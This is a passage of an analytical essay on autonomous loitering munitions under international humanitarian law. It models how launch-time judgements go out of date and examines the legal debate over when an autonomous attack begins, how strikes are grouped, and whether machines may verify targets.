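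So far, a strike on a real radar has counted as a success. But in the opening example, the officer's judgement at launch also depended on the farms being empty. Suppose a condition like that stops being true at a constant rate of 10% an hour. The chance that it still holds after t hours is e^−0.1t.

| Time since the last information | One fact still holds | Three independent facts all still hold |
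|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 98% | 95% |
| 2.5 hours | 78% | 47% |
| 9 hours | 41% | 7% |

Most homing missiles fly for less than ten minutes, while the longest endurance advertised for the Harpy and the Harop is nine hours. An officer may well rely on several facts at once, for instance that no civilians are near the targets, that the radars still belong to the enemy and that friendly troops have not entered the area.

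The risk grows from the time someone last checked the facts, which may be well before launch. If the reconnaissance pictures were three hours old when the munition took off, the chance that the farms were still empty would be only 74% at launch and 58% after a search of two and a half hours. Fresh information just before launch can therefore reduce the risk as much as a shorter flight.

A larger search area also makes the assumptions behind an attack more likely to fail. If the area contains ten villages and each has a 1% chance an hour of filling with displaced people, the assumption that all of them are empty fails at a rate of about 10% an hour. Doubling the area to take in twenty such villages doubles the rate, and the chance that the assumption survives two and a half hours falls from 78% to 61%. The strike may still be safe if the assumption fails, because one crowded village does not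 affect the judgement about a radar fifteen kilometres away.

The rate of failure is also partly under the attacker's control. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, suggests using autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians out for the duration of the operation. If a navy could close off a stretch of sea so well that the rate fell to 0.1% an hour, there would be a 99% chance that the assumption still held after nine hours. Long searches are most dangerous where the attacker can neither control nor observe who enters the area, which is usually the case on enemy-held farmland.

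### Where the models are too simple

Software that misidentifies an object once is more likely to misidentify it again, so recognition errors are not independent. Jacques gives an example in which munitions falsely report an average of 10% of non-targets as targets, but misidentify some kinds of object more often than others. If one munition has already misidentified an object, the chance that a second will do the same is 14.5%. He warns that the correlation will be strongest when munitions fly the same path in the same direction.

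The munition in the earlier example could cover the officer's 40 square kilometres in 13 minutes, so if it circled for two and a half hours it would pass over the same ground about eleven times. If the chance of a false match were independent on each pass, the expected number of false matches would be 2.25. If each object always produced the same reading, later passes would add no false matches and the expected number would stay at 0.2. The actual figure lies between the two, because vehicles come and go, and the weapon scans the same barn from new angles and in changing light. Extra time over a fixed area therefore adds less risk of mistaken identity than the same time over new ground, but information about civilians goes out of date just as fast.

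Errors can also cluster. Suppose the software makes no false matches in good weather but wrongly matches 2% of look-alikes in fog, and half of all missions meet fog. The average error rate is still 1%, but the risk that a single munition searching 100 square kilometres with no real targets makes a wrong strike is 32%, compared with 39% if the rate were 1% in all weather. However, twenty munitions launched into the same fog would tend to make wrong strikes together, and tests flown only in good weather would have found no false matches.

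A constant rate describes civilian movement poorly. Civilians travel in families and convoys, go to market in the morning and flee when shelling starts. A road might be almost certain to stay empty between 2 and 5 a.m. and almost certain to fill by 7. For a munition launched at 4 a.m., a two-hour search could be acceptable and a four-hour search reckless, but in a constant-rate model the risk would rise only gradually between them. The first explosion in an area may also cause people nearby to leave.

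Enemies try to raise the false-match rate with decoys. If they place four in the 100 square kilometres, each of which fools the software half the time, the chance that the munition hits a wrong object rises from 20% to 57%. Kish counts decoys, non-combatants and objects of little strategic value all as false targets, but destroying a plywood radar in an empty field harms nobody. The models measure wasted and mistaken strikes. Only some of these endanger civilians, and how many do depends on where the enemy puts the decoys.

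Dividing a search area among several munitions raises the risk of a wrong strike. One munition searching 100 square kilometres has a 20% chance of hitting a wrong object. If ten munitions search ten square kilometres each, the chance that at least one does so is 37%, because a correct strike by one does not stop the other nine from searching. The attacker can expect 1.6 correct strikes instead of 0.7, so using ten may still be militarily worthwhile.

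Letting the munitions communicate does not necessarily help. In Gillen's simulation, a munition that mistakes clutter for a target can pass on the location and draw others to a place with no target. Gillen found that this cooperation helped make up for weak warheads but could not by itself compensate for a higher false target attack rate.

### When more time makes a strike safer

Longer endurance can also reduce the risk of a wrong strike. A weapon with fuel to spare can check the target again before it strikes, or wait until people have moved away. By the "go for broke" logic, the pressure to accept a doubtful match is greatest when little flying time remains, so a longer flight at least postpones that pressure.

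Repeated observation can improve identification. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) distinguishes detecting an object from recognising what it is, and gives the example of the International Ice Patrol, whose airborne radar picks up ships as well as icebergs. The patrol flies overlapping sweeps so that it normally detects each object at least twice, then works out the object's course and speed, which is enough to tell a ship from an iceberg without anyone seeing either. Kish likewise assumes that a sensor performs better when it covers ground more slowly, though it then searches a smaller area in the same time.

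In the illustrative model, requiring the munition to match an object twice could greatly reduce the risk of a wrong strike. If the two looks were independent, the false-match rate would drop from 1% to 0.01%, and the risk over 100 square kilometres would drop from 20% to about a quarter of 1%. If the second look repeated half of the first look's mistakes, the risk would still be about 11%. A second look therefore has to provide different information, for example from another angle or another kind of sensor.

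The second look can come from another munition. *Cooperative Control Simulation Validation Using Applied Probability Theory* (Schulz, 2003) reports from earlier studies that munitions identify targets more accurately when they work together. Jacques simulated two munitions that attacked only if both recognised the target. With a high false target attack rate of 0.05 per square kilometre and a powerful warhead, the chance of destroying the target rose from 20% to 49%. At a rate of 0.005, it fell from 72% to 70% because the pair rejected some real targets. At that lower rate, a commander who cared only about destroying the target might drop the second check, although it would still prevent some wrong strikes.

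Both benefits depend on how the weapon spends its time. Watching one vehicle for ten minutes can reduce the risk of a wrong strike, but using that time to fly over new ground adds objects that the weapon could mistake for targets. Waiting for a safer moment also requires a way to tell that the present one is unsafe. An operator watching the Harop's camera might hold off until families near a command post have left. A munition with only a radar seeker cannot detect the families, so however long it can fly, it is no more likely to strike after they have left than while they are there.

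## When an autonomous attack begins and ends

A munition that searches for hours can endanger the people below it throughout the search. Lawyers disagree about whether the whole search counts as an attack. Some hold that the attack starts when an officer activates the weapon, while others hold that it starts only when the weapon finds a target or uses force against one.

The disagreement has practical effects because most rules that protect civilians during fighting apply to "attacks". Article 57(2)(b) requires people to cancel or suspend an attack in certain circumstances, and an officer cannot suspend an attack that has not begun. The rule of proportionality compares the civilian harm and the advantage expected from an attack, so the result can depend on how many strikes the attack includes. Article 49's definition of an attack gives no start or end point.

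Some duties apply regardless of when the attack begins. The duty of constant care covers military operations in general, so it applies while the weapon is searching. The duties in Article 57(2)(a) fall on people who plan or decide upon an attack, which they do before it begins. So on every view, somebody has to think about civilians before activation, and the views differ mainly over what the law requires afterwards.

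### Possible starting points

The SIPRI report *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) describes two ways to find the start of an attack. One is to ask when a person or object comes into direct danger, and the other is to look for the act that sets off the attack.

The test of direct danger can place the start of an attack at several different moments. A radar crew might be in direct danger once the munition starts comparing signals with its target profile, because anything in the search area could then produce a match. The danger might instead become direct only when the software identifies their radar as a possible target, or when it selects that radar for a strike. With a Harpy, the earliest and latest of these moments could be hours apart.

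If an attack must begin with a human act, this suggests that it begins at activation, since the weapon needs no further human input. The ICRC treats each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages an object as a separate attack, and holds that each of these attacks begins at activation. It argues that the law requires humans to assess whether an attack is lawful, and that with an autonomous weapon they can do so only before activation. It adds that a treaty on mines treats laying a mine in much the same way.

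The argument from human assessment explains why someone must judge the strikes by the time of activation, but planners would have to do that even if the attack started later. Sari objects that the ICRC's timing rests on the assumption that humans must make every legal assessment, not on the law of targeting. A better reason to accept an early start is that the duty to cancel or suspend the attack then clearly applies for the whole search.

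But the ICRC's position has the odd consequence that whether an attack is under way can depend on what happens later. If a munition searches for three hours and finds nothing, it has engaged no one, so on the ICRC's wording there was no attack, but if it strikes a radar in the third hour, an attack has been under way since launch. An officer in the second hour cannot know which will happen, so the sensible reading is that the officer must treat every strike that could still happen as an attack in progress.

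### The comparison with mines

The 1996 mine treaty, Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, repeats much of Additional Protocol I's ban on indiscriminate attacks, but it bans indiscriminate "use", which it defines as certain kinds of "placement". It also requires advance warning before anyone lays mines that may affect civilians, much as Additional Protocol I does for attacks. Someone who lays a mine must therefore satisfy these rules when they lay it, even if no vehicle passes for months. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac conclude that activating an autonomous weapon is probably the closest equivalent to placing a mine.

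The comparison shows that states have been willing to apply rules about attacks at the moment a person leaves a weapon to act on its own, but it does not establish that an attack starts then. The drafters may have written "use" because they considered it equivalent to an attack, as Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac suggest. They may equally have wanted the rules to apply at placement without deciding whether placement was an attack.

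The lawyer Diego Mauri draws the opposite conclusion from the example of mines. According to Sari, Mauri uses Article 49 and what the standard 1987 commentary on the Protocol says about laying mines to conclude that a weapon system attacks "when it releases force" against a selected target.

The comparison with a mine also fits less well for some weapons, because a mine is dangerous where it lies, while a munition may first have to fly to its search area. A Harpy needs no human input after launch, so launch counts as activation, but even at top speed it would take about 65 minutes to reach a patrol area 200 kilometres away. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac suggest a possible exception for weapons that start to search only when they reach their area of operation. Under that exception, an officer who heard about the displaced people during the flight out would be cancelling a planned attack rather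 than suspending one in progress.

### Starting at selection or release

If an attack starts only when the weapon selects a target or releases force, it is usually very short. A clear benefit of this view is that by then there is a particular radar in a particular place to assess. Sari regards the start of an attack as contested, but his reading of proportionality fits a late start best. He argues that the rule does not apply until there is a specific target, because nobody can estimate the harm or the military advantage without knowing what the target is and what surrounds it.

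The drawback is that no person takes part in those last moments, so only the weapon could make the main legal assessments when they fell due. Sari accepts that a sufficiently capable machine could make some of these assessments, whereas the ICRC insists that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful. Their disagreement about timing is therefore largely about what people may delegate to machines.

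The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a working paper for the UN expert group, does not tie the word "attack" to any technical event. In a passage that Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac quote, it states that a single firing might be only one part of an attack and that mere activation might not be an attack at all. The point about activation is easy to accept for a Phalanx gun, because a crew that switches one on in mid-ocean has attacked nobody if no missile ever comes. It is harder to accept for a Harpy, which a crew launches to destroy something.

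### Ending, pausing and starting again

Under the direct danger test, an attack ends when it no longer poses a direct danger. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac list three ways this could happen with an autonomous weapon: (1) someone deactivates it or it destroys itself, (2) it runs out of ammunition, or (3) it stops searching.

Pauses are harder to classify. An officer might order a munition to stop searching while a column of buses crosses the area, then let it start again. This could be one attack that the officer suspended and resumed, or two attacks. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac note that a new attack presumably requires new legal assessments, whereas resuming a suspended one may not. An attacker could therefore save effort by calling every interruption a suspension. But an officer who paused because the facts had changed would still have to check whether they had changed back.

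New instructions raise the same problem. If the officer uses the pause to add a type of lorry to the target profile, there is a strong case for calling what follows a new attack, because nobody has yet judged whether striking those lorries would be lawful.

A weapon can also break off without a human command, as a Harpy can when a radar goes silent during its dive. If an attack starts when the weapon selects a target, a crew that switches its radar on and off three times could face three attacks, with no human decision between them, rather than the one it would face if the attack started when the weapon was activated.

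### One attack or several

Once we know when an attack starts, we still need to determine how many attacks a mission contains. Kwik, a specialist in the law of targeting, argues in *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024) that people disagree about whether autonomous weapons are lawful partly because they mean different things by "attack".

Many people hold that a commander must make a legal judgement for each attack. If every shot is an attack, the commander must judge every shot, and no weapon may fire on its own. One judgement can cover a great deal of autonomous activity if everything that follows one activation is a single attack. Kwik rejects both extremes and groups strikes into attacks by how close they are in time and space.

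The Asser Institute (2024), the Dutch research centre where Kwik works, illustrates the difference with an example. At noon a commander activates an autonomous weapon against a tank platoon, and it fires seven shots at four tanks. At 3 p.m. the commander uses it against four tanks guarding a city's main routes, and it fires six shots. There are thirteen attacks if each shot counts as one, eight if each target does, and two if each activation does. Kwik's method gives five. The institute doesn't explain why, but presumably the platoon's tanks were close enough together for firing on them to count as one attack, while firing on each of the tanks on separate routes counts as its own attack.

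Kwik's approach fits the ordinary view that a burst of fire at a platoon is one event. Its weakness is that closeness depends on context, so two commanders could group the same strikes differently. As the Asser Institute notes, humanitarian interests favour narrow groupings, while military efficiency favours broad ones. A commander who wants fewer checks has an incentive to group strikes broadly.

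The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack, even if it involves several shots at once. It does not conclude that all autonomous weapons are unlawful, because the commander may judge all the engagements in advance. This narrow definition of an attack would rule out autonomous weapons only if the commander also had to judge each attack separately, shortly before it happens. Whether an advance judgement is good enough is a separate dispute.

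### Advantage from the attack as a whole

The number of attacks matters most for proportionality, because states including France, the United Kingdom and the United States assess the advantage of an attack "as a whole". This makes military sense, since destroying one radar in a chain may achieve little when its neighbours cover the same sky, but destroying the whole chain opens a route for aircraft.

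But counting this way can also hide an excessive strike. Suppose an attacker expects to destroy four modern radars without harming anyone, and a fifth, nearly useless radar at the cost of ten civilian lives. Taken alone, the fifth strike would very likely be excessive. If the attacker compares the ten deaths with the value of all five radars, the total may look acceptable. Without a limit on what can be counted, an attacker could even include each strike's contribution to winning the war.

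The ICRC's condition that an attack as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits comes from a 2017 study by the International Law Association. The ICRC also requires the strikes to be connected, for example by all being meant to destroy one composite military objective, such as an air-defence system. Strikes by non-autonomous weapons can be part of the same attack.

Even then, the attacker must weigh the value of each strike against that strike's expected civilian harm. The larger operation affects that value. If the fifth radar covers the one remaining gap in the enemy's defences, destroying it may be worth far more than the equipment itself. But if it covers nothing useful, the value of destroying the other four does not help to justify the ten deaths. The ICRC holds that when strikes are not connected in this way, the attacker must consider the advantage of each one separately.

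Limits on time and area do not by themselves connect one strike to another. An order to destroy any radar found in forty square kilometres before noon sets both limits, but the strikes may serve no common purpose.

Article 51(5)(a) also forbids attackers to bombard several clearly separate military objectives in a city, town or village as if they were one. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac ask whether this also prevents a user from programming a weapon to strike several distinct targets in one mission without further authorisation. It probably does not forbid such missions outright, because the rule concerns what counts as one objective, not what counts as one attack. But an attacker must still treat three clearly separate radars in a town as three objectives.

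### A six-hour patrol

Suppose an officer activates an uncrewed aircraft carrying several small missiles at 6 a.m. and sets it to search for radars until noon. It strikes one radar at 6.40. At 9 a.m. the officer learns that buses full of displaced people have stopped beside a second radar, thirty kilometres from the first. The aircraft strikes that radar at 10.30.

| View | Number of attacks | When judgement on the second strike is due | What the officer can stop at 9 a.m. | How advantage is counted |
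|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each engagement is an attack from activation | Two, both starting at 6 a.m. | By 6 a.m. | The second attack, already under way | Strike by strike, in light of any larger operation that connects them |
| Each attack starts at selection | Two, each starting when the software selects a radar | In planning, and again at selection | A planned attack | The starting point does not settle this |
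| Each attack starts at the release of force | Two, starting just before 6.40 and 10.30 | In planning, and again before release | A planned attack | The starting point does not settle this |
| Everything after one activation is one attack | One, from 6 a.m. to noon | By 6 a.m., for the whole patrol | The rest of the single attack | Both radars together, against all the expected harm |
| Strikes close in time and space form one attack | Probably two | Separately for each attack | The second attack, if it has begun, or the plan for it | Probably separately |

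At 9 a.m. the starting point makes less difference than it first appears, because Article 57(2)(b) covers cancelling an attack as well as suspending it. Even if the attack has not begun, and so cannot be suspended, the officer can still cancel it. Whenever the attack is taken to begin, the officer should call off the second strike if it would now cause excessive harm, provided the news arrives in time and the aircraft can receive an order.

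Whether the strikes count as one attack or two could matter more. Suppose the patrol's purpose was to protect bombers that crossed the area at 8 a.m. and were home by 10. The strike at 6.40 helped them, but the one at 10.30 could not. Someone who treats the whole patrol as one attack might still weigh the bombers' safe passage against the deaths beside the second radar. Under the ICRC's approach, the officer should have foreseen at 6 a.m. that any strike after the bombers' return would need its own justification. Setting the aircraft to stop searching at 10 would have prevented the 10.30 strike.

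## How long a judgement made at launch stays valid

In the patrol example, the officer activated the aircraft at 6 a.m. and it struck the second radar at 10.30, so the judgement behind that strike was four and a half hours old. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac note that people can decide to use force further in advance with autonomous weapons than with traditional ones, and that they base this decision on assumptions about conditions at the time of the strike. They think states still have to settle how far in advance people may make the legally required assessments.

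An officer who launches a searching weapon has to assess whether everything it may strike will be a lawful target, whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and whether any feasible precautions remain. Events during the flight can make any of these assessments wrong, sometimes within seconds.

### Targets that stop being lawful

An object that is a military objective by nature, location, purpose or use can lose that status with little change in what a weapon's sensors measure. A soldier can also stop being a lawful target with little change in those measurements.

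| Possible target | Why it is lawful to attack | What would end that | Would a target profile show the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-defence radar | Nature | The attacker's own side captures it, or destroying it no longer brings any advantage | No, the signal can stay the same |
| Lorry carrying troops | Use | The army gives it back to its owner | No, it is still the same lorry |
| Bridge the enemy is about to cross | Purpose | The enemy picks another route | No |
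| Hill overlooking a road | Location | The front line moves | No |
| Enemy soldier | Combatant status | Surrender, or a wound that leaves the soldier defenceless | Not reliably |

The ICRC considers objects that are military by nature, such as radars, tanks and warships, the least risky targets for autonomous weapons. Their contribution to the enemy's military action varies little, so a judgement made at launch is more likely to still be valid hours later. They are also easier to tell apart from civilian objects. A weapon that searches for the sonar signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, but one that searches for utility trucks used by soldiers could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

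But an object's military nature meets only half of the test for a military objective, because destroying it must also offer a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. Sari cites the jurist Frits Kalshoven's view that this requirement effectively stops commanders from relying on abstract categories alone. "Enemy radars of this type" is an abstract category, so an officer who launches a Harpy also needs some reason to think that destroying any such radar in the area will still offer a definite advantage hours later.

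Objects that count as military only because of how they are used are much harder to judge in advance. A profile can describe a lorry but not what somebody is using it for. In case of doubt, the Protocol requires attackers to presume that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is civilian. States also disagree about how sure an attacker must be. According to Sari, Norway requires that the target be more likely than not lawful, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty".

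The difference could greatly change how long a search may last. Suppose an army has borrowed every lorry of one type in an area to carry troops, and each hour returns about 10% of those it still has. The chance that any one of these lorries is still in military use falls below 90% after little more than an hour, and below 50% after about seven hours. If "reasonable certainty" meant 90%, the same facts would support a search of seven hours under one standard and one hour under the other. These states' standards don't give a percentage, and Sari thinks a fixed threshold is a mistake, because the certainty required should depend on the military advantage and the risk of misidentification.

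A person's status can change fastest of all. The ICRC points out that a soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds. There is no single agreed way to surrender. France and Belgium treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. A sensor may also have difficulty distinguishing a soldier laying down a rifle from one about to shoulder it. An officer cannot know at launch who will surrender, so a lawful attack on people would depend on the weapon recognising surrender when it happens. The ICRC doubts that a weapon using a generalised profile could do this reliably.

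### Harm and advantage that change during the flight

Proportionality depends on civilian harm and military advantage, and both vary with the place and time of the strike. The ICRC counts indirect harm as well as deaths and damage near the target, with no limit of time or distance, as long as the attacker could reasonably foresee it. Suppose a radar stands next to an electricity substation that supplies a hospital. In the morning the hospital has a working generator, but by noon the generator has run out of fuel. A strike on the radar that also knocked out the substation would now cause far more harm, even though nobody had moved closer to the radar.

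The military advantage of destroying a target can also change without the munition detecting it. If commanders cancel the air raid that a radar threatens, or other strikes destroy the neighbouring radars first, destroying that radar may become far less or far more valuable, but the munition's seeker would receive the same signal.

A judgement made at launch can stay valid through more change when the expected military advantage clearly outweighs the expected harm to civilians. If an officer expects a strike on an important radar to harm no civilians, a single farm worker returning to a nearby field may not make the attack disproportionate. If the officer has accepted a serious risk to one family to strike a minor radar, the arrival of a second family could. An officer who can barely justify an attack at launch therefore has good reason to allow only a short search, or none. This is especially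 true in cities, where civilians and soldiers are often close together and damage to power or water supplies can affect people far from the blast.

### Precautions based on old information

A warning broadcast at dawn may reach everyone living in a village, but not a family that arrives at nine. An officer may choose an autonomous munition because every remotely piloted drone is in use, but a drone may become available an hour later. If the officer could have known this, waiting might have been a feasible precaution.

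The ICRC holds that attackers need up-to-date information at launch and must keep collecting it during the attack as far as feasible. Instructions issued in advance are not enough on their own. This concern predates autonomous weapons: Sari cites a 1973 commentary on the draft Protocol that gave those who launch an attack separate duties from those who plan it, because the planners' observations might be partly wrong and circumstances might have changed profoundly. He also reports that the Danish and Norwegian military manuals do not treat a target's inclusion on an approved list as sufficient verification. Under the Norwegian manual, soldiers who lose sight of a person they plan to attack must identify that person again.

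A reported case from 2026 shows that old information can lead to disaster even when people choose the target. On 28 February, during the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in the city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children, according to The Decoder. US military records still listed the site as a naval facility. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that satellite images had shown separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017. The strike was not an autonomous attack. US forces used AI software to help select targets in the war, but sources cited in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attribute this error to people.

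Later reports also describe too much trust in software. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), relays an American report that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system with no link to the main military intelligence database. Some staff reportedly expected the Maven targeting software to flag outdated information. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026), citing CNN, reports that the targeting platform did contain warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts rely largely on unnamed sources, and both could be true if they concern different systems or staff. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported on 13 July that lawmakers were demanding the findings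 of the Pentagon's investigation. On 20 September, 凤凰网 reported that the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility.

If the reports are right, the judgement about the school was roughly ten years out of date before the missile took off, so a shorter flight would have made no difference. Limits on how long a weapon may search therefore help only if someone has also checked the information on which the launch is based.

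### The ICRC's "all possible strikes" requirement

The ICRC concludes that users of autonomous weapons must judge every possible strike in advance. Its argument runs as follows:

1. The rules on attacks bind people, so people must determine whether an attack is lawful.
2. After activation, an autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without human intervention.
3. People can therefore make the legal assessments only before activation.
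4. At that point they do not know what will trigger a strike, or when and where it will happen.
5. They must therefore assess all possible strikes, over the whole area and the whole period, and allow for all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes.
6. They can do this only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

The ICRC bases its opening premise partly on the wording of Article 57. It also argues that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so only human decisions and actions can put the law into practice. In a 2026 edition of the paper, which Sari quotes, the ICRC states that legal determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes".

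On this view, the officer must decide how long the judgement will hold. Suppose several thousand displaced people are camped 20 kilometres from the search area. They could reach it in five hours on foot, at four kilometres an hour, or in 30 minutes by bus, at 40 kilometres an hour. If the officer knows that buses are on their way to the camp, a two-hour search would be hard to justify unless someone can watch the road and stop the munition.

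People can sometimes make legal assessments after activation, so the argument that they can do so only beforehand goes too far. A weapon that can strike without human intervention may still allow it, as the supervised weapons now in service do, and the ICRC wants future weapons to allow it wherever feasible. An operator who is watching can keep assessing the situation. But the strike will go ahead if the operator does nothing, so the judgement made at launch must still be sufficient on its own. If nobody can recall a Harpy after launch, that judgement is also the last one a person makes about the attack.

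The ICRC also says that users must "ensure" that all possible strikes will comply with the law. Taken literally, this is impossible, because even a ten-minute search leaves some chance that an important fact has changed. When states negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, a draft said that attackers "shall ensure" that they had identified their targets as military objectives. According to Sari, the United Kingdom objected that this absolute obligation was unrealistic, and states settled on a duty to do everything feasible.

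The ICRC could reply that the ban on directing attacks at civilian objects does not depend on what is feasible. Elsewhere in its paper, it applies a more realistic standard, saying that a user should be "reasonably satisfied" that an attack will not be indiscriminate. Because the requirement also covers only reasonably foreseeable changes, it is strict but possible to meet. An officer would have to consider the buses but would not have to rule out every conceivable accident.

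What an officer can foresee also depends on what the armed forces try to find out. The ICRC requires decisions to draw on all sources reasonably available at the time. If another unit had reported the buses an hour earlier and nobody had checked its reports, the officer could not easily call their arrival unforeseeable.

### Why Sari thinks verification continues after launch

Sari agrees that the officer must make many judgements before launch, but argues that verification cannot be complete by then. He divides verification into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target legally, and individuation, which means confirming that the object about to be struck is the one those judgements concern. Until a searching weapon finds something, there is no specific object to confirm, so the duty to verify must continue after activation.

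He bases this mainly on the wording of Article 57, which requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", not the class they belong to. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the object in front of a sensor is one, rather than a lorry. NATO's rule that the attacking unit must positively identify a target has a similar rationale, since headquarters may have approved that target days or weeks earlier.

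Sari also cites the case of Dragomir Milošević before the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The appeals judges refused to base the lawfulness of attacks on the character of the zones where they took place, and looked at who had been targeted in each incident. This supports his view that an officer cannot simply declare everything in an area a lawful target. The case is weaker evidence about when verification must happen, because the judges were assessing attacks that had already taken place.

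People and machines can share the four parts in different ways. Sari compares the Harpy with a hypothetical use of the SPICE-250, in which the bomb searches an area for several types of target.

| Part of verification | Harpy | SPICE-250 searching for several types of target |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The munition detects radar signals in its area | The bomb's camera detects possible targets |
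| Assessing reliability | People set the required certainty, and the munition tests each signal against it | People set the required certainty, and the software compares each object with features it has learned |
| Legal characterisation | People complete it before launch by defining the class of radars | People complete it before launch, unless the software changes its own profiles |
| Individuation | The munition confirms a particular radar and strikes at once | The bomb ranks the objects it finds, chooses one and tracks it until impact |

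Sari considers the Harpy's share of the targeting work modest, because a hostile radar signal is the feature that defines its class of targets. The SPICE-250 would do more of this work. Its software would rely on learned visual features as substitutes for the legally relevant ones, so a vehicle could have the right shape without being a military objective. After choosing a vehicle, the bomb would also have to keep track of it until impact. If the software could change its own target profiles, it would also be doing part of the legal characterisation.

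This account of the Harpy seems slightly too generous. A signal can identify a type of radar, but not necessarily who is operating it or whether destroying it would still offer any advantage. If the attacker's own troops have just captured the radar, the munition may find a perfect match even though the radar is no longer a military objective. So part of the legal characterisation may also be unfinished at launch. This supports Sari's conclusion that verification continues after launch, but undermines his claim that people can complete the legal characterisation beforehand.

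Sari also thinks that proportionality cannot be judged until there is a specific target. The Italian lawyer Daniele Amoroso reaches a similar conclusion in a 2020 book that Sari quotes. He writes that judging proportionality at the planning stage is adequate only for autonomous weapons that do not loiter and that carry out deliberate missions, meaning planned attacks on targets known to exist.

Loitering makes advance estimates of civilian risk less reliable, as Amoroso argues, but it does not always prevent them. A weapon circling over empty ocean to find enemy warships may present almost the same civilian risk for hours. An estimate's reliability depends on how much the surroundings can change before the strike. Loitering usually gives them more time to change and makes the location of the strike uncertain.

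### Three ways to comply

Someone or something must carry out any duties that arise only after launch. Sari identifies three options, each with a serious drawback.

Armed forces could have an operator review each strike after the weapon finds a target. The weapon would need a working radio link to send the operator enough information to judge the strike, and waiting for an answer would slow the attack. A Harpy's radar seeker would not show whether families were nearby, so the operator would need another source, such as a drone with a camera. If the operator had to approve every strike, the weapon would no longer be autonomous. If the operator could only veto strikes, the weapon would remain autonomous, but the strike would go ahead if the link failed.

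Another option is to automate the assessment. Sari reports near-universal agreement that AI at its current level cannot make the contextual value judgements that proportionality requires. The works he cites date from 2016 to 2024, so they are weak evidence about what the most capable AI systems can do now. Even with better software, the munition would need sensors that can detect civilians. A Harpy with a far more capable computer but the same radar seeker would still have no information about the village. The munition would also need current information about what the target is worth to the wider operation.

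Designers could instead program the weapon to break off whenever it detects a possible risk to civilians, so that it never has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. This requires less of the software, but it would rule out many attacks that the law allows, and Sari accepts that it would severely limit the weapon's usefulness. The rule might work reasonably well for avoiding harm to people in some environments, but civilian objects are harder to avoid because many military targets are near houses, roads and power lines. Enemies could also exploit the rule by parking their radars beside houses.

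A weapon can break off an attack to protect civilians only if it can detect that they are at risk. An officer could load a map of villages into a radar-hunting munition and forbid strikes near them, but the map would not show a camp set up after launch. The ICRC's proposal to use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians depends on the choice of area rather than the weapon's ability to detect people. That makes it more practical for a weapon like the Harpy, as long as civilians stay out of the area.

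### Whether a machine may make legal assessments

People disagree about timing partly because they disagree about what the law regulates. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac describe two readings. The first is that the law regulates only effects, so armed forces may divide tasks between people and machines however they like as long as the results are lawful. The second is that the law also requires humans to make certain judgements, so even a machine that performed perfectly might not satisfy it.

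The lawyers Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti take the strictest view of the requirement for human judgement. According to Sari, they argue that autonomous weapons are unlawful because the law requires attackers to exercise discretion and automated systems cannot do so. Sari thinks the ICRC must reach the same conclusion if it holds that machines may never make legal assessments, because only the weapon can verify a target that nobody has yet found. But neither the ICRC nor most states regard all autonomous weapons as unlawful, so he concludes that the ICRC should give up the absolute rule.

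The ICRC may have an answer in narrow cases. If a warship's crew activates a gun against incoming missiles in an empty stretch of ocean, they can judge beforehand that striking anything with a missile's speed and trajectory would be lawful. The gun then only has to check whether an object matches. Sari would still call this check part of verification, but the machine would not have to settle any open legal question. This answer becomes less convincing as the range of possible targets and surroundings grows, as with lorries on a busy road, where a match in shape leaves most of the legal question unanswered.

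A defensive gun firing at missiles far from any civilian is a difficult case for Lieblich and Benvenisti, since a law that required fresh discretion before every shot would forbid even that. Their objection is stronger for a weapon that searches for people, because somebody has to interpret their behaviour at the moment of attack.

By contrast, Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to do it. He points out that states have never agreed that the law requires human judgement in selecting and engaging targets, and he expects that machines may one day do the analysis at least as well as people. The lack of agreement supports his claim that there is no settled prohibition, but it does not establish that delegating the analysis to a machine is lawful.

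A long search with a simple weapon is not easy to justify under Jensen's position either. If the law requires an analysis, somebody or something has to complete it. A Harpy compares radar signals but does not estimate civilian harm, so its user must rely on the estimate made before launch, which becomes more uncertain as time passes.

The British lawyer William Boothby also thinks machines may take precautions. Sari quotes his argument that Article 57(2) is "agnostic" about who takes them, because it is written in the passive voice. The argument fits the duty to cancel or suspend an attack, which does not name anyone, better than the duties of verification and proportionality in Article 57(2)(a), which fall expressly on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Boothby is also cautious about what machines can do, and in a 2016 book he thought autonomous attack decisions were unlikely to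 comply with the law for the foreseeable future, except in unusual places without civilians.

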